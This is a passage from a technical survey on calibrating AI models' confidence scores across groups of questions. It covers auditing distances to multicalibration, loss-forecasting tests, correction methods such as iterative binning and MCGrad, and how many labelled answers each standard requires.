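Another measure is how far the score is from one that would pass. For plain calibration, the *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change in the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to extend this to groups. For the *worst-group distance*, we find the smallest change that would calibrate each group separately, multiply it by the group's share of the data, and take the largest result. The *distance to multicalibration* is the smallest change that would calibrate all groups at once.

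Their main example uses only three kinds of question and two groups. To apply it to an assistant, suppose the three kinds are equally common and every answer has a score of 0.5.

| Kind of question | In "medicine" | In "asks for a number" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other medicine | Yes | No | 80% |
| Medicine, asking for a number | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Geography, asking for a number | No | Yes | 80% |

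Accuracy is 50% in both groups, so the score is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is 0. If accuracy on geography rises to 80.1%, accuracy on questions that ask for a number becomes 50.05%. A single score would have to be 0.5 for medicine and 0.5005 for numerical questions, but medical questions that ask for a number belong to both groups and can't have both scores. The only multicalibrated score left is the true accuracy of each kind of question, and the distance rises from 0 to just over 0.3.

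The jump is the same however small the increase. No finite sample can reliably distinguish an accuracy of exactly 80% from one arbitrarily close to it, so no audit can estimate this distance in general. Derhake and colleagues find the same problem for the distance to calibrated multiaccuracy.

Small changes in accuracy never change the worst-group distance much. In the example, it rises only from 0 to about 0.0003. But a developer can't use it to judge how much work remains. In some cases, a score's worst-group distance is tiny, yet every score with half that distance is very different from the original.

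Derhake and colleagues avoid both problems with a third measure, the distance to the nearest score that is calibrated in every group and every intersection of groups. This equals the average distance to calibration within each separate combination of groups, weighted by how common the combination is. In the example, the combinations are the three kinds of question, so the distance is about 0.3 both before and after the small increase in accuracy. Auditors can estimate bounds on this distance when there are few combinations and none is very rare. But k groups can form up to about 2^k combinations, and in the worst case the number of labelled answers needed grows exponentially with k.

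Despite these results, an auditor can still check a standard that has a tolerance. A score that is off by 0.05 points in one group meets any sensible tolerance, and the auditor doesn't need to know how far it is from perfection. The gaps are also easy to compute for a short list of groups. For large classes of groups, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that even approximating the multicalibration error can be computationally intractable.

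### Using a second model to find failures

When there are too many possible groups to list, a second model can search for them. Each answer contributes a loss of (y − f(x))² to the Brier score, where f(x) is the confidence score and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The confidence score implies a forecast of that loss, f(x)(1 − f(x)). If a score of 0.8 is right, for example, the loss should average 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study when a second model, trained on labelled cases, can forecast the loss better than the confidence score does.

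In the running example, every answer has a score of 0.8, so the implied loss is 0.16 everywhere. The actual loss averages 0.22 in medicine, where 70% of answers are right, and 0.10 in geography, where 90% are. A second model given only the subject can forecast 0.22 and 0.10. Its *advantage*, the amount by which it lowers the mean squared error of the loss forecast, is 0.06² = 0.0036.

The 0.06 comes directly from the calibration gap, because for any answer

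(y − f(x))² − f(x)(1 − f(x)) = (1 − 2f(x)) × (y − f(x)).

At a score of 0.8, the first factor is −0.6, so a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy produces an error of 0.06 in the loss forecast. If confidence matches accuracy at every score in every group the second model can identify, the forecast has no error that the second model could correct.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that this works in both directions:

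½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The error in the middle covers tests built from the second model's forecasts and weights each gap by 1 − 2f(x). On the right, the second model may also blend its forecast with the implied one. An advantage of 0.02 therefore proves an error of at least 0.01. But an error of 0.05 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0025, so a small failure can be hard to detect this way.

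The method cannot detect miscalibration at a score of 0.5, because the squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. An assistant that gave every answer 0.5 would forecast its squared loss perfectly even if 90% of its answers were right. Repeating the test with other loss functions solves this, because they fail at scores other than 0.5.

Gollakota and colleagues tried the method on two standard datasets, about credit default and bank marketing, with six kinds of predictor and four kinds of second model. The second models' advantage grew with the predictor's worst-group calibration error. For the badly calibrated predictors, the advantage was also larger in the groups with larger errors. It was negligible in every group for the well-calibrated predictors. The experiments support the theorem, but they don't show how well the test would work on an assistant because none of the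 predictors was a language model.

To test whether an assistant's confidence reflects its reliability, an auditor can train a second model on one set of labelled answers and compare its loss forecasts with the assistant's on a fresh set. If the second model's forecasts are more accurate, the assistant's confidence is miscalibrated in a way that the second model can detect, and the auditor can look for the problem in the answers where the two forecasts differ most. If they aren't more accurate, the assistant has passed only against that kind of model with that much training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same equivalence between forecasting loss and detecting miscalibration to models that may decline to answer, where the ability to forecast mistakes limits how well a model can choose which answers to withhold.

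As with the tests in outcome indistinguishability, the standard being checked depends on what the second model is given. It checks plain calibration if it is given only the score, and multicalibration if it is also given the question and answer. It may also be given the assistant's internal activations, or information the assistant never had, such as patients' histories that a hospital adds. If the second model found errors using those histories, the hospital would have good reason to correct the score for its own use, but the errors would not be evidence that the assistant misjudged the information it was given.

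## Correcting a score that fails

When an audit finds a group in which confidence and accuracy differ, the developer can correct the confidence scores without retraining the assistant or changing its answers. In each method in this section, the developer fits the correction on a calibration set and then applies it to the scores of new answers. The simplest method, plain calibration, replaces each score value with the overall accuracy of the answers that received it. It changes nothing in the running example, because the constant score of 0.8 already equals the overall accuracy.

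### Regression on group indicators

Ordinary regression is enough to reach multiaccuracy. The developer picks one number λ(g) for each group and adds it to the score of every answer in that group:

new score = f(x) + Σ λ(g) × g(x)

As before, g(x) is 1 if the answer belongs to the group and 0 if not. The regression chooses the λ values that give the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. At that minimum, a small change in any λ(g) no longer helps, so the derivative with respect to each one is zero:

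2 × E[g(x) × (new score − y)] = 0, for every group g.

This is the multiaccuracy condition with no error left. Detommaso and colleagues give the proof in this form.

The regression can handle overlapping groups because it sets all the λ values together. In the running example, it subtracts 0.1 for medicine, adds 0.1 for geography, subtracts 0.1 for questions that ask for a number and adds 0.1 for the rest. A medical question that asks for a number gets 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is the assistant's accuracy on such questions. The corrected score also matches the accuracy in the other three cells, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, the lowest possible for any score based on these two properties.

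The regression does so well here because the effects of the two properties add up. Accuracy is 20 points lower in medicine than in geography for both types of question, and 20 points lower on numerical questions in both subjects. Suppose instead that medical questions that ask for a number are the only hard ones:

| Questions | Accuracy, running example | Accuracy, one hard cell | Regression score in both cases |
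|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, asking for a number | 60% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Other medicine | 80% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Geography, asking for a number | 80% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Other geography | 100% | 90% | 1.0 |

Accuracy is still 70% in medicine and 70% on numerical questions. The regression depends only on such group averages, so it produces the same four scores as before. These scores are multiaccurate, but each is now 10 points off. They don't even have plain calibration, since only 90% of the answers scored 1.0 are right. The developer could add "medical questions that ask for a number" as a group, but that requires knowing which combination matters.

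Adding numbers to a score can also push it below 0 or above 1. Detommaso and colleagues therefore use a logistic version, which adds the λ values to the log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), and converts the result back to a probability. This version also makes the group averages match, but it assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale. In the running example they don't, so the logistic scores, about 0.56, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.96, are each off by roughly 4 percentage points.

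Regression needs a list of groups. *Multiaccuracy Boost*, the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces the list with an auditor, a simple learning algorithm such as a small decision tree. The auditor predicts the error f(x) − y from the features of each case, first across all cases and then separately for those scored above and below 0.5. If its best prediction correlates with the real errors by more than the tolerance, the algorithm adjusts the score in the opposite direction and runs the auditor again. The split at 0.5 supports a "do no harm" guarantee that if the original score classified some group well and the auditor can identify that group, the correction can't make classification there much worse. If nearly all of an assistant's scores are above 0.5, the split leaves nearly all cases on the same side.

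Kim and colleagues found that this approach could make gender detection from photographs more accurate for groups such as black women, even though the auditor was not given race or gender. It worked better when the auditor used image features from a separately trained network than when it used the predictor's own internal features. This suggests giving the auditor information that the original score may not have used.

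### Patching one cell at a time

Multicalibration requires corrections that depend on the score as well as the group. The basic algorithm, a variant of one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, applies one patch after another. Detommaso and colleagues call it *iterative grouped histogram binning*:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each group and each score value, find the cell's share of all answers, w, and the gap between its accuracy a and its score v.
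3. If every group's total of w × (a − v)² over its score values is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise take the cell with the largest w × (a − v)², change the score of all its members from v to a, round again and return to step 2.

The algorithm has to stop because every patch uses up some of a limited supply. If a cell has accuracy a, giving all its members the score v produces an average squared error of

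a × (1 − a) + (a − v)².

The first term doesn't depend on the score. Moving the score to a removes the second term, so the Brier score over all answers falls by w × (a − v)². The Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so if every patch lowers it by at least τ, there can be at most 1/τ patches. Rounding undoes a little of each reduction, but on a fine enough grid every patch still lowers the Brier score.

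In the running example, let the groups be medicine, geography, questions that ask for a number and questions that don't. Each group contains half the answers and starts with a 10-point gap, so patching any one of them would lower the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by patching medicine first.

| Patch | Answers it changes | Old score | New score | Brier score afterwards |
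|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.1600 |
| 1. Medicine at 0.8 | All medicine | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1550 |
| 2. No number, at 0.8 | Other geography | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1450 |
| 3. Number, at 0.7 | Medicine, asking for a number | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1425 |
| 4. No number, at 0.7 | Other medicine | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1400 |

After the first patch, geography as a whole is still 10 points underconfident, and correcting it would gain 0.005. But the questions that don't ask for a number and still have a score of 0.8 are now all about geography, and the assistant gets all of them right. They are 20 points underconfident, so patching them gains more, 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and the algorithm does that first. After the fourth patch, every cell's score equals its accuracy.

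Unlike the regression, patching also solves the variant with one hard cell. It moves medicine to 0.7, splits it into 0.5 and 0.9, and raises geography to 0.9. The Brier score falls to 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the regression.

To score a new answer, the developer replays the list of patches in order. If the question is medical and asks for a number, the answer's score starts at 0.8, drops to 0.7 at the first patch and to 0.6 at the third, while the other two patches don't apply to it. The order matters because if the third patch came first, no answers would be at 0.7 yet and the patch would change nothing.

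The general limit on the number of patches is much higher than the four in the example, because a group's error can be spread thinly over many score values. Detommaso and colleagues state a limit of 4/α² patches for a tolerance of α. The procedure would make all four patches in the example only if the tolerance were below 0.0025, and at a tolerance of 0.002 the limit is a million patches.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original version starts from a score of 0.5 for everyone, checks the cells in turn instead of searching for the worst one, and skips any cell that holds too small a fraction of its group. Their proof tracks the squared distance between the score and the true probabilities, which falls with every patch, as the Brier score does here. A developer can also start from an existing score, as in the example, and keep whatever information it already contains.

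### How patching overfits

The stopping proof concerns the calibration set. On those answers every patch lowers the Brier score, even a patch that only fits noise. New answers are different. Suppose a cell has n answers in the calibration set, a true accuracy of a and a true gap of δ between accuracy and score. The patch moves the score to the observed accuracy, which misses the true accuracy by a random amount with variance a(1 − a)/n. For new answers in that cell, the average squared error therefore changes by

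a(1 − a)/n − δ².

Patching a cell chosen in advance helps on average only if the true gap between its confidence and accuracy is larger than one standard error of its measured accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, that standard error is about 13 percentage points for a cell with 10 answers and 1.3 points for a cell with 1,000.

Suppose an assistant is right on 80% of answers in every group and always reports 0.8, so it has nothing to correct. Its developer sorts 1,000 calibration answers into 50 separate groups of 20 and changes the reported confidence for each group to its observed accuracy. On average, the Brier score appears to improve, falling from 0.160 to 0.152 on the calibration set, but it rises to 0.168 on new answers.

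Overfitting usually shows up as a Brier score that keeps falling on the calibration set but levels off or rises on held-out answers. Detommaso and colleagues tested the basic algorithm on six question sets, with three kinds of initial score for each. It improved on the uncorrected score in all 18 cases, but in 17 of them its Brier score on test answers was worse than that of plain calibration.

The search for the worst cell adds to the problem, since it favours cells whose gaps look large by chance. A subtler problem is that the cells in multicalibration depend on the current scores, which depend on earlier patches learned from the same data. By the third patch in the running example, the algorithm checks "numerical questions at 0.7", a cell that didn't exist until the first patch created it. Multiaccuracy, by contrast, needs accuracy estimates only for a fixed list of groups, so the developer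 can work out beforehand how many answers would make all of them reliable.

Kim and colleagues' theory avoids this by assuming a fresh sample for every round, which requires many labelled answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the algorithm learns from the sample. The algorithm submits a cell's current average score as a guess at the cell's accuracy, which it cannot query directly. The procedure returns "close enough" unless the guess is clearly off, in which case it returns an estimate with random noise added. Most queries therefore reveal almost nothing about individual answers.

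The noise follows the rules of *differential privacy*, a standard originally meant to protect people in a database by ensuring that changing any one record barely affects the output. An algorithm whose output barely depends on any single answer can't have memorised the sample, so its findings should also hold for new answers. Reusing the sample this way takes less data than drawing a fresh one each time, and later algorithms need even less.

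### Larger cells, sloped patches and early stopping

Detommaso and colleagues' own variant, *iterative grouped linear binning* (IGLB), takes a more practical approach to overfitting. It makes four changes.

The most important change is to use larger cells. IGLB uses cells such as all medical answers scored 0.8 or less, or 0.8 or more, instead of only those scored exactly 0.8. These cells contain many more answers, so their accuracy is easier to estimate. In principle, removing the errors in these larger cells also removes the error at each value, because the total error at 0.8 is the total error up to 0.8 minus the total error up to the next lower value. If the cumulative errors only have to be within a tolerance, these two can have opposite signs, and the error at 0.8 can then be twice as large as either.

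A larger cell contains different scores, and shifting them all by the same amount may suit none of them. Suppose half the answers in a cell have a score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 50%, while the other half have a score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%. The average gap is 15 points. Subtracting 0.15 gives 0.45 and 0.75, both 5 points off. IGLB fits a straight line on the log-odds scale instead:

new log-odds = A + B × old log-odds

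The fit sets A and B to minimise squared error within the cell. If the scores take only two values, the line can match the accuracy at each value exactly. A slope B below 1 pulls the scores closer together, which an overconfident assistant often needs.

The other two changes are stopping rules. Before the algorithm starts, the developer sets aside part of the calibration set as a validation set. The algorithm stops as soon as a patch fails to lower the Brier score on the validation set. It also stops if the next cell to patch holds less than a minimum share of the answers. Because this second rule ends the whole run instead of skipping the cell, one tiny group with a huge apparent gap can end the correction while moderate errors remain in larger groups.

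Detommaso and colleagues tested the first two changes separately. Larger cells brought the basic algorithm to within 0.003 of IGLB's Brier score on all six question sets, while sloped patches made the algorithm worse on five of the six. A slope is useful once the cells are large, but nearly all answers in each of the original small cells have the same score, so the extra parameter only fits noise.

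An algorithm that stops early because the validation score has stalled may not have reached its tolerance. The theorem that guarantees multicalibration then no longer applies, so the developer has to audit the corrected score on fresh answers to find out which groups meet the standard.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that when correction stops also matters, using simulated data where the true relationship is known. The best stopping point came after nearly the same total correction whether the steps were large or small, and it came later with larger calibration sets. Choosing it by cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the validation set, worked well throughout. Rules like IGLB's did slightly worse because they permanently set aside part of the data for monitoring.

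In the simulations, using more groups and finer score bins improved calibration but slightly raised the squared error, especially when many cells were small. An ordinary boosting algorithm trained only to reduce squared error reached a lower squared error than the multicalibration algorithm did. The proof that patches lower the Brier score still holds with unlimited data, but on a finite sample each extra cell adds some estimation error, and patching a cell with no real gap brings no improvement to offset it.

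### Boosted trees with the score as an input

Patching one cell at a time becomes slow and awkward when there are thousands of possible groups. MCGrad, a method from Tax and colleagues at Meta, uses *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a standard tool for data in tables, to find the groups that need correcting. A decision tree sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, then assigns a correction to each final category. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors.

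MCGrad's main idea is to include the current confidence score among the features. A tree can then split on whether a question is about medicine, whether it calls for a numerical answer, and whether the score is above 0.75. The resulting leaf is a cell in the sense of multicalibration. The developer lists the features but doesn't need to define the cells, because the trees find them.

One round of trees is not enough. Those trees sort answers by their old scores, but multicalibration concerns the new ones. Suppose the first round moves some medical answers from 0.9 to 0.75 and others from 0.6 to 0.75. If the answers now at 0.75 are miscalibrated as a set, no tree in that round could have targeted them, because none of them had that score yet. MCGrad therefore feeds the new score back in as a feature and fits another set of trees:

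new log-odds = θ × (old log-odds + sum of the new trees)

The factor θ is usually slightly above 1. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, so its total correction tends to fall a little short. θ supplies the rest in one step, which would otherwise take many trees.

Tax and colleagues guard against overfitting in MCGrad by using *log loss* on a validation set to choose the number of rounds. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. If the first round increases this loss, MCGrad keeps zero rounds and returns the original score.

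MCGrad also limits how small a leaf can be, based on the leaf's scores. Among answers scored 0.99, a small leaf can easily contain no errors, and the trees would then push its confidence towards 1. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of f(x) × (1 − f(x)) over a leaf to be at least 20. That takes 80 answers at a score of 0.5, 125 at 0.8 and about 2,000 at 0.99. For an assistant with mostly high scores, the correction needs a lot of data on the answers that users are most likely to trust without checking.

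On 11 public datasets about subjects such as income, credit and health insurance, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups. An implementation of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced it by 1.4%, but this comparison favors MCGrad because the older algorithm was correcting only a short list of named groups. On those named groups alone, Tax and colleagues measured reductions of 54% for MCGrad and 36% for the older algorithm. MCGrad's reductions ranged from 3% on a medical dataset with 11,000 records to 93% on census employment data with 3.2 million. Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled the remaining error on six of the 11 datasets.

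MCGrad also improved prediction accuracy on these datasets. Part of the gain probably came simply from adding trees, because the original scores came from logistic regression, which can't represent interactions between features.

Meta, which developed MCGrad, reports results from a harder test on its own products. Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with *Platt scaling* on 27 models from one Meta platform, all of which were already boosted trees. Platt scaling fits a single line on the log-odds scale to all cases, so it aims only at plain calibration. In live A/B tests, where each version handled part of the traffic, the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models and replaced the existing version.

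On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86%. The median gain in log loss was only 1.4%, while the median ECE fell by more than half. In a later round with 65 models, MCGrad improved log loss for 80.3%.

Some models got worse despite the safeguards. In the later round, ECE rose by at least 26% after the correction for the tenth of models with the worst results. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most to mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. Engineers can't detect that mismatch with a validation set drawn from the training data.

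These figures are good evidence that the correction rarely harms a production model and often helps it. They are weaker evidence that it improves multicalibration, because the published production results cover accuracy and overall calibration but not calibration within groups. The method is also untested on text. To use it for an assistant, a developer would first have to turn each question and answer into features, such as subject, language, length or an embedding.

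### What boosting converges to, and how fast

Ye and Li treat patching, Multiaccuracy Boost and similar methods as versions of one procedure. In each round, an auditor proposes a correction that is correlated with the remaining errors, and the algorithm adds a multiple of it to the score. They prove what the procedure converges to, how quickly it converges and what a developer can conclude when it stops.

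With ideal data and suitable step sizes, the procedure converges to the lowest-loss score that can be reached by adding the auditor's corrections to the original score. This score has no error left on any correction the auditor could propose, or on any sum of them.

The benefit of summing corrections depends on which corrections the auditor can propose. If it can only shift whole groups from a fixed list, summing the shifts produces nothing new, and the procedure ends at the same scores as regression on group indicators. If it can propose small trees, their sums can describe far more complicated patterns than any single tree, so the guarantee covers many groups that no single tree could pick out. In Ye and Li's simulations without explicit groups, an auditor limited to constant shifts within score bins barely helped, while linear and tree auditors greatly reduced both bias and squared error.

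The speed of correction depends on how well the auditor finds errors. Ye and Li assume that each proposed correction lines up with the remaining error at least κ times as well as the best possible one, where κ is between 0 and 1. For smooth losses in general, the excess loss after B rounds is at most proportional to 1/(κ²B). For squared error, each round removes at least κ²/4 of the remaining excess loss. With κ = 0.5, that is one-sixteenth per round, so 72 rounds are enough to remove 99% of the excess.

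Tax and colleagues have a related result for MCGrad that gives developers a quantity to monitor. The multicalibration error on the training data is limited by the square root of a quantity that depends on how much one more round would change the score, plus how far the trees are from the best possible fit. If the trees fit well and another round would barely change the score, little error remains on the training data.

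Ye and Li also justify the rule developers use in practice, which is to stop when the auditor's best proposal shows an error below some threshold α on the data. Given enough labelled answers, the procedure reaches that point after a number of rounds at most proportional to 1/α², or to log(1/α²) for squared error. The true error on every reachable correction, relative to the correction's size, is then below 2α/κ.

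That last phrase matters a great deal for small groups. For a group with a share w of all answers, the guarantee limits the gap between average confidence and accuracy to 2α/(κ√w). With α = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, average confidence can be off by up to 8 percentage points for a group with a quarter of the answers, and by up to 40 for a group with 1%. The developer also doesn't know κ, because finding it would mean comparing the auditor's proposals with the best possible ones. If questions about drug doses for children make up 1% of those an assistant gets, a completed run doesn't ensure that its confidence is right for those questions, so the developer has to check that group directly.

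## Budgeting labelled data and computation

Audits and corrections both need labelled answers, which are often the most expensive part of the work. In 2026 theorists determined how many labels each standard requires in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number depends on the tolerance ε, the number of groups |G| (written k below) and, when the family of groups is infinite, how flexible the family is.

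The usual measure of a family's flexibility is its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of cases that its groups can split in every possible way. The family "questions longer than t words", with one group for each t, has d = 1, because some t includes a given question and another excludes it, but no t includes the shorter of two questions and excludes the longer one. If each group instead contains the questions for which a weighted sum of 20 embedding coordinates exceeds a cut-off, with one group for each choice of weights and cut-off, d = 21.

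### How the number of labels grows

| Standard | Labelled answers needed | Growth of each term when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Any finite family of tests | log(number of tests)/ε² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, a few fixed groups | 2^k/ε² | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized score | log k/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 4 and 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed score | log k/ε² + (log k)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 4 and 6.3 times |
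| Multicalibration, many groups | log k/ε² + 1/ε³ | 4 and 8 times |
| Multicalibration, infinite family | d/ε² + 1/ε³ | 4 and 8 times |
| Multicalibration, infinite family searched only through an optimizer | d/ε³ | 8 times |
| Swap multicalibration, infinite family | d/ε³ | 8 times |

A *randomized score* may give the same answer a different confidence each time, while a *fixed score* always gives it the same one.

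*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that multicalibration to within error ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, even with randomized scores. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth showed that fixed scores can achieve the same rate, and gave the rate for finite families of tests. In November, Lu and colleagues settled the rate for calibrated multiaccuracy. Okoroafor provided the results for infinite families.

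These formulas leave out constants and most logarithmic factors, so they show how requirements grow as the tolerance ε shrinks but don't give exact label counts. At ε = 0.01, the terms 1/ε², 1/ε^(5/2) and 1/ε³ are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The number of labels needed for multicalibration, which grows roughly as 1/ε³, may differ from a million, but halving the tolerance to 0.005 will multiply it by about eight.

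Adding groups requires little extra labelled data by comparison. The earlier example with twenty yes-or-no properties, combined four at a time, had 77,520 groups. The natural logarithm of that number is 11.3, so at ε = 0.01 the group term is about 113,000, while the other term is 1,000,000. Squaring the number of groups would only double the group term.

With very few groups, a simpler method needs less data. The developer splits the answers into every combination of groups and uses the observed accuracy in each combination as the confidence for its answers. Two groups make at most four combinations, which requires on the order of 40,000 labels at ε = 0.01. Seven overlapping groups can make 128 combinations, at which point the method no longer needs less data. Because all answers in a combination get the same confidence, the method also discards any information in the original score about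 individual answers.

Changing the error measure doesn't reduce the requirement. If a standard limits the average squared gap, the exponent falls from 3 to 3/2, but a typical gap of 0.01 becomes a squared gap of 0.0001, and 0.0001^(−3/2) is a million, the same as 0.01^(−3).

Predicting more than one number takes much more labelled data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives the exponent as 3 for a single probability and as the number of predicted quantities plus 2 in general. An assistant that gave separate probabilities for "right", "partly right" and "wrong" would be predicting two free numbers, since the three must add up to 1. The exponent would then be 4, and the scale at ε = 0.01 would be 100 million. This is a good reason to keep correctness labels binary where possible.

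Earlier proven guarantees were much worse. In the same measure, the guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is about 1/ε⁷, which is 10 million at a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 1,000 for 1/ε³. The practical methods in the previous section often do better than their guarantees, but nobody has proved that they reach the optimal rate.

### Where the exponent 3 comes from

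Counting the tests shows why 1/ε³ labels are enough. As with outcome indistinguishability, one test can capture a group's whole calibration error by accepting right answers at some score values and wrong answers at the others. With m score values, there are 2^m ways to make that choice for each group. This gives k × 2^m tests for k groups, and the logarithm of that number is about log k + m. Rounding scores to m values adds an error of about 1/m, so keeping that error within ε takes about 1/ε values. The formula for finite families of tests then gives (log k + 1/ε)/ε², which is the rate for multicalibration.

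A proof that no method can do better needs an example in which a small family of groups forces the learner to find out almost everything. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses a staircase as its example. For ε = 0.01, the staircase can be pictured as about 100 equally common kinds of question, ordered from hardest to easiest. The assistant's accuracy rises by a small step from each kind to the next, and a hidden pattern shifts some of the steps slightly.

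Suppose a score gives 0.6 to several kinds of question. Because accuracy rises along the staircase, 0.6 is too high for all the kinds before some point and too low for all the kinds after it. The score would therefore be miscalibrated on a group containing only the earlier kinds. The staircase could be cut in about 100 places, but combinations of groups from a much smaller family can approximate every cut. A score calibrated on this family must therefore be close to the true accuracy for most kinds of question.

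A score that close also reveals the hidden pattern, so learning the score is at least as hard as learning the pattern. To detect a shift of about one percentage point in one kind of question, the learner needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 labels of that kind. With 100 kinds, the total is about a million, or 1/ε³ with ε = 0.01. Plain calibration needs fewer labels because a constant score equal to the overall accuracy passes, so the learner only has to estimate that one number.

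The staircase is a worst case. Questions do vary in difficulty, but the theorists chose its groups and hidden pattern to make learning as hard as possible. An assistant whose accuracy depends mainly on subject and question type may need far fewer labels.

Calibrated multiaccuracy has a smaller exponent because coarser rounding is enough. In the method of Lu and colleagues, a score of 0.83 on a grid of tenths would be rounded to 0.8 with 70% probability and to 0.9 with 30% probability, so the average rounded score is still 0.83. Some answers rounded to 0.8 had higher original scores and others had lower ones. With a well-chosen grid, these differences nearly cancel, which reduces the rounding error from about 1/m to about 1/m². At ε = 0.01, ten values are then enough, compared with 100 for multicalibration. Replacing 1/ε with 1/√ε in the calculation above gives 1/ε^(5/2).

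The cancellation works over all answers together, but not inside every group. If the medical answers at 0.8 mostly started above 0.8, then most of them were lowered, and those changes don't cancel. Calibrated multiaccuracy also stops needing fewer labels than multicalibration once log k reaches about 1/ε, although at ε = 0.01 that would take about e^100 groups.

### Randomized and fixed scores

Randomized confidence scores are awkward to use. Two people who get the same answer to the same question can see different scores by chance. Someone who trusts answers scored above 80% could keep asking until the score is high enough. An auditor investigating a complaint would need a record of the random draws to reproduce the score.

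Tossing each coin once and keeping the result, the obvious remedy, can destroy calibration. In the earlier example, a randomized score gave the values 1/3 and 2/3, in different proportions, to two equally common cases with labels 0 and 1. That score had an ECE of zero, but if each case permanently keeps one of the two values, the ECE is at least 1/6.

Fixing the coins does no harm when every case is rare, because the effects of many small choices average out. For very common cases, the developer can estimate accuracy directly. With ε = 0.01 and a million labels, fixing the coins is safe for cases that occur less than about once in a million examples, while a direct estimate takes about 10,000 occurrences, or 1% of the data. Neither approach works for cases between those two frequencies.

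Noarov and Roth's solution uses the data available on each case to limit its possible scores. The algorithm uses one part of the sample to compute a confidence interval for each case's accuracy. The interval is narrow for common cases and spans 0 to 1 for cases that hardly appear in the sample. A randomized learner may then use only score values near the interval. When the algorithm fixes the random choices, a common case has only a few similar values available, so the choice among them matters little. At ε = 0.01, the new guarantee requires about 10⁶ labelled examples, while the best earlier guarantee for fixed scores required about 1/ε⁶, or 10¹².

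A "case" here is the input to the score. If that input is the full text of a question and answer, most cases are rare, and a factual answer that recurs has the same label every time. If it is only the subject and the type of question, the same case recurs thousands of times with different labels, and the intervals become useful.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is different because fixed scores need more data than randomized ones. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proved that fixed scores need at least about 1/ε^(5/2) labels. Lu and colleagues then showed that randomized scores need that many too, and that fixed scores need even more. With 1,000 groups and ε = 0.01, the larger term in the bound is about 100,000 for a randomized score and 410,000 for a fixed one. Their construction for fixed scores can also take exponential time, so for now it is mainly of theoretical interest.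 A developer who insists on fixed scores saves less than expected by choosing this weaker standard.

### Small domains

The usual definition weights a group's error by its share of all answers, which makes small domains look impractical to cover. Suppose questions about children's drug doses are 1% of traffic and the standard allows an error of 0.1 within that domain. The weighted tolerance ε is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and 1/ε³ is a billion. If the developer samples that domain separately and treats it as its own population, ε is 0.1 and 1/ε³ is 1,000.

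The figure of a billion is too high, even for random sampling. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose error in each cell shrinks with the square root of the number of answers in that cell, apart from a logarithmic factor. Reaching an error of 0.1 then requires about 100 answers per cell, or 1,000 in a domain with ten score values. But a random sample of all traffic would need 100,000 answers to include 1,000 from this domain, and 99,000 of the labels would go to other domains.

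No algorithm can avoid this dependence on a group's own data. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) studied the related task of classifying cases well in every group at once. In the worst case, the excess error in some group is at least of order √(log k / (n × w)), where n is the sample size, w is the group's share, and n × w is therefore the number of labelled cases from that group.

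A thousand labels per domain is a reasonable starting point. If accuracy is around 80%, that is enough to estimate a domain's overall accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the answers are spread evenly over ten score values, the estimate for each value is only good to within about 8 points. Fifty domains would take 50,000 labels, or 100,000 if the developer wants a fresh set of the same size to audit the correction.

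Smaller samples may prove nothing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language-model judges that were recalibrated in one domain and used in another. It had 40 items in each of eight domains, too few for its mathematical guarantee to be informative. That takes about 1,000 labels per domain, and even then the guarantee can only prove that a recalibration has failed.

Oversampling a domain distorts the overall averages, so the developer has to reweight the answers. If a domain supplies 10% of the labels but only 1% of traffic, each of its answers should have a weight of 0.1 in any calculation about all traffic, and every other answer a weight of 1.1.

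### Where labels come from

Unlike exam questions, users' questions don't come with an answer key, so a person or program has to judge whether each answer is right. Those judgments will sometimes be wrong.

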